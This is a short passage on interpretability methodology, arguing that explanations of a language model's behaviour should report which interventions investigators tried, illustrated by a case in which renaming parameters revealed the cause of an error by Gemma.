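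A Bayesian network also comes with a complete list of its variables, so a program can test every cause that an explanation leaves out, but nobody has such a list for a language model. The investigator found the cause of Gemma's error only because they thought to rename the parameters, and an influence that nobody thinks to edit will not appear in the results. An explanation of a language model should therefore state which changes the investigators tried, so that readers can tell whether the investigators ruled out a cause or never considered it.
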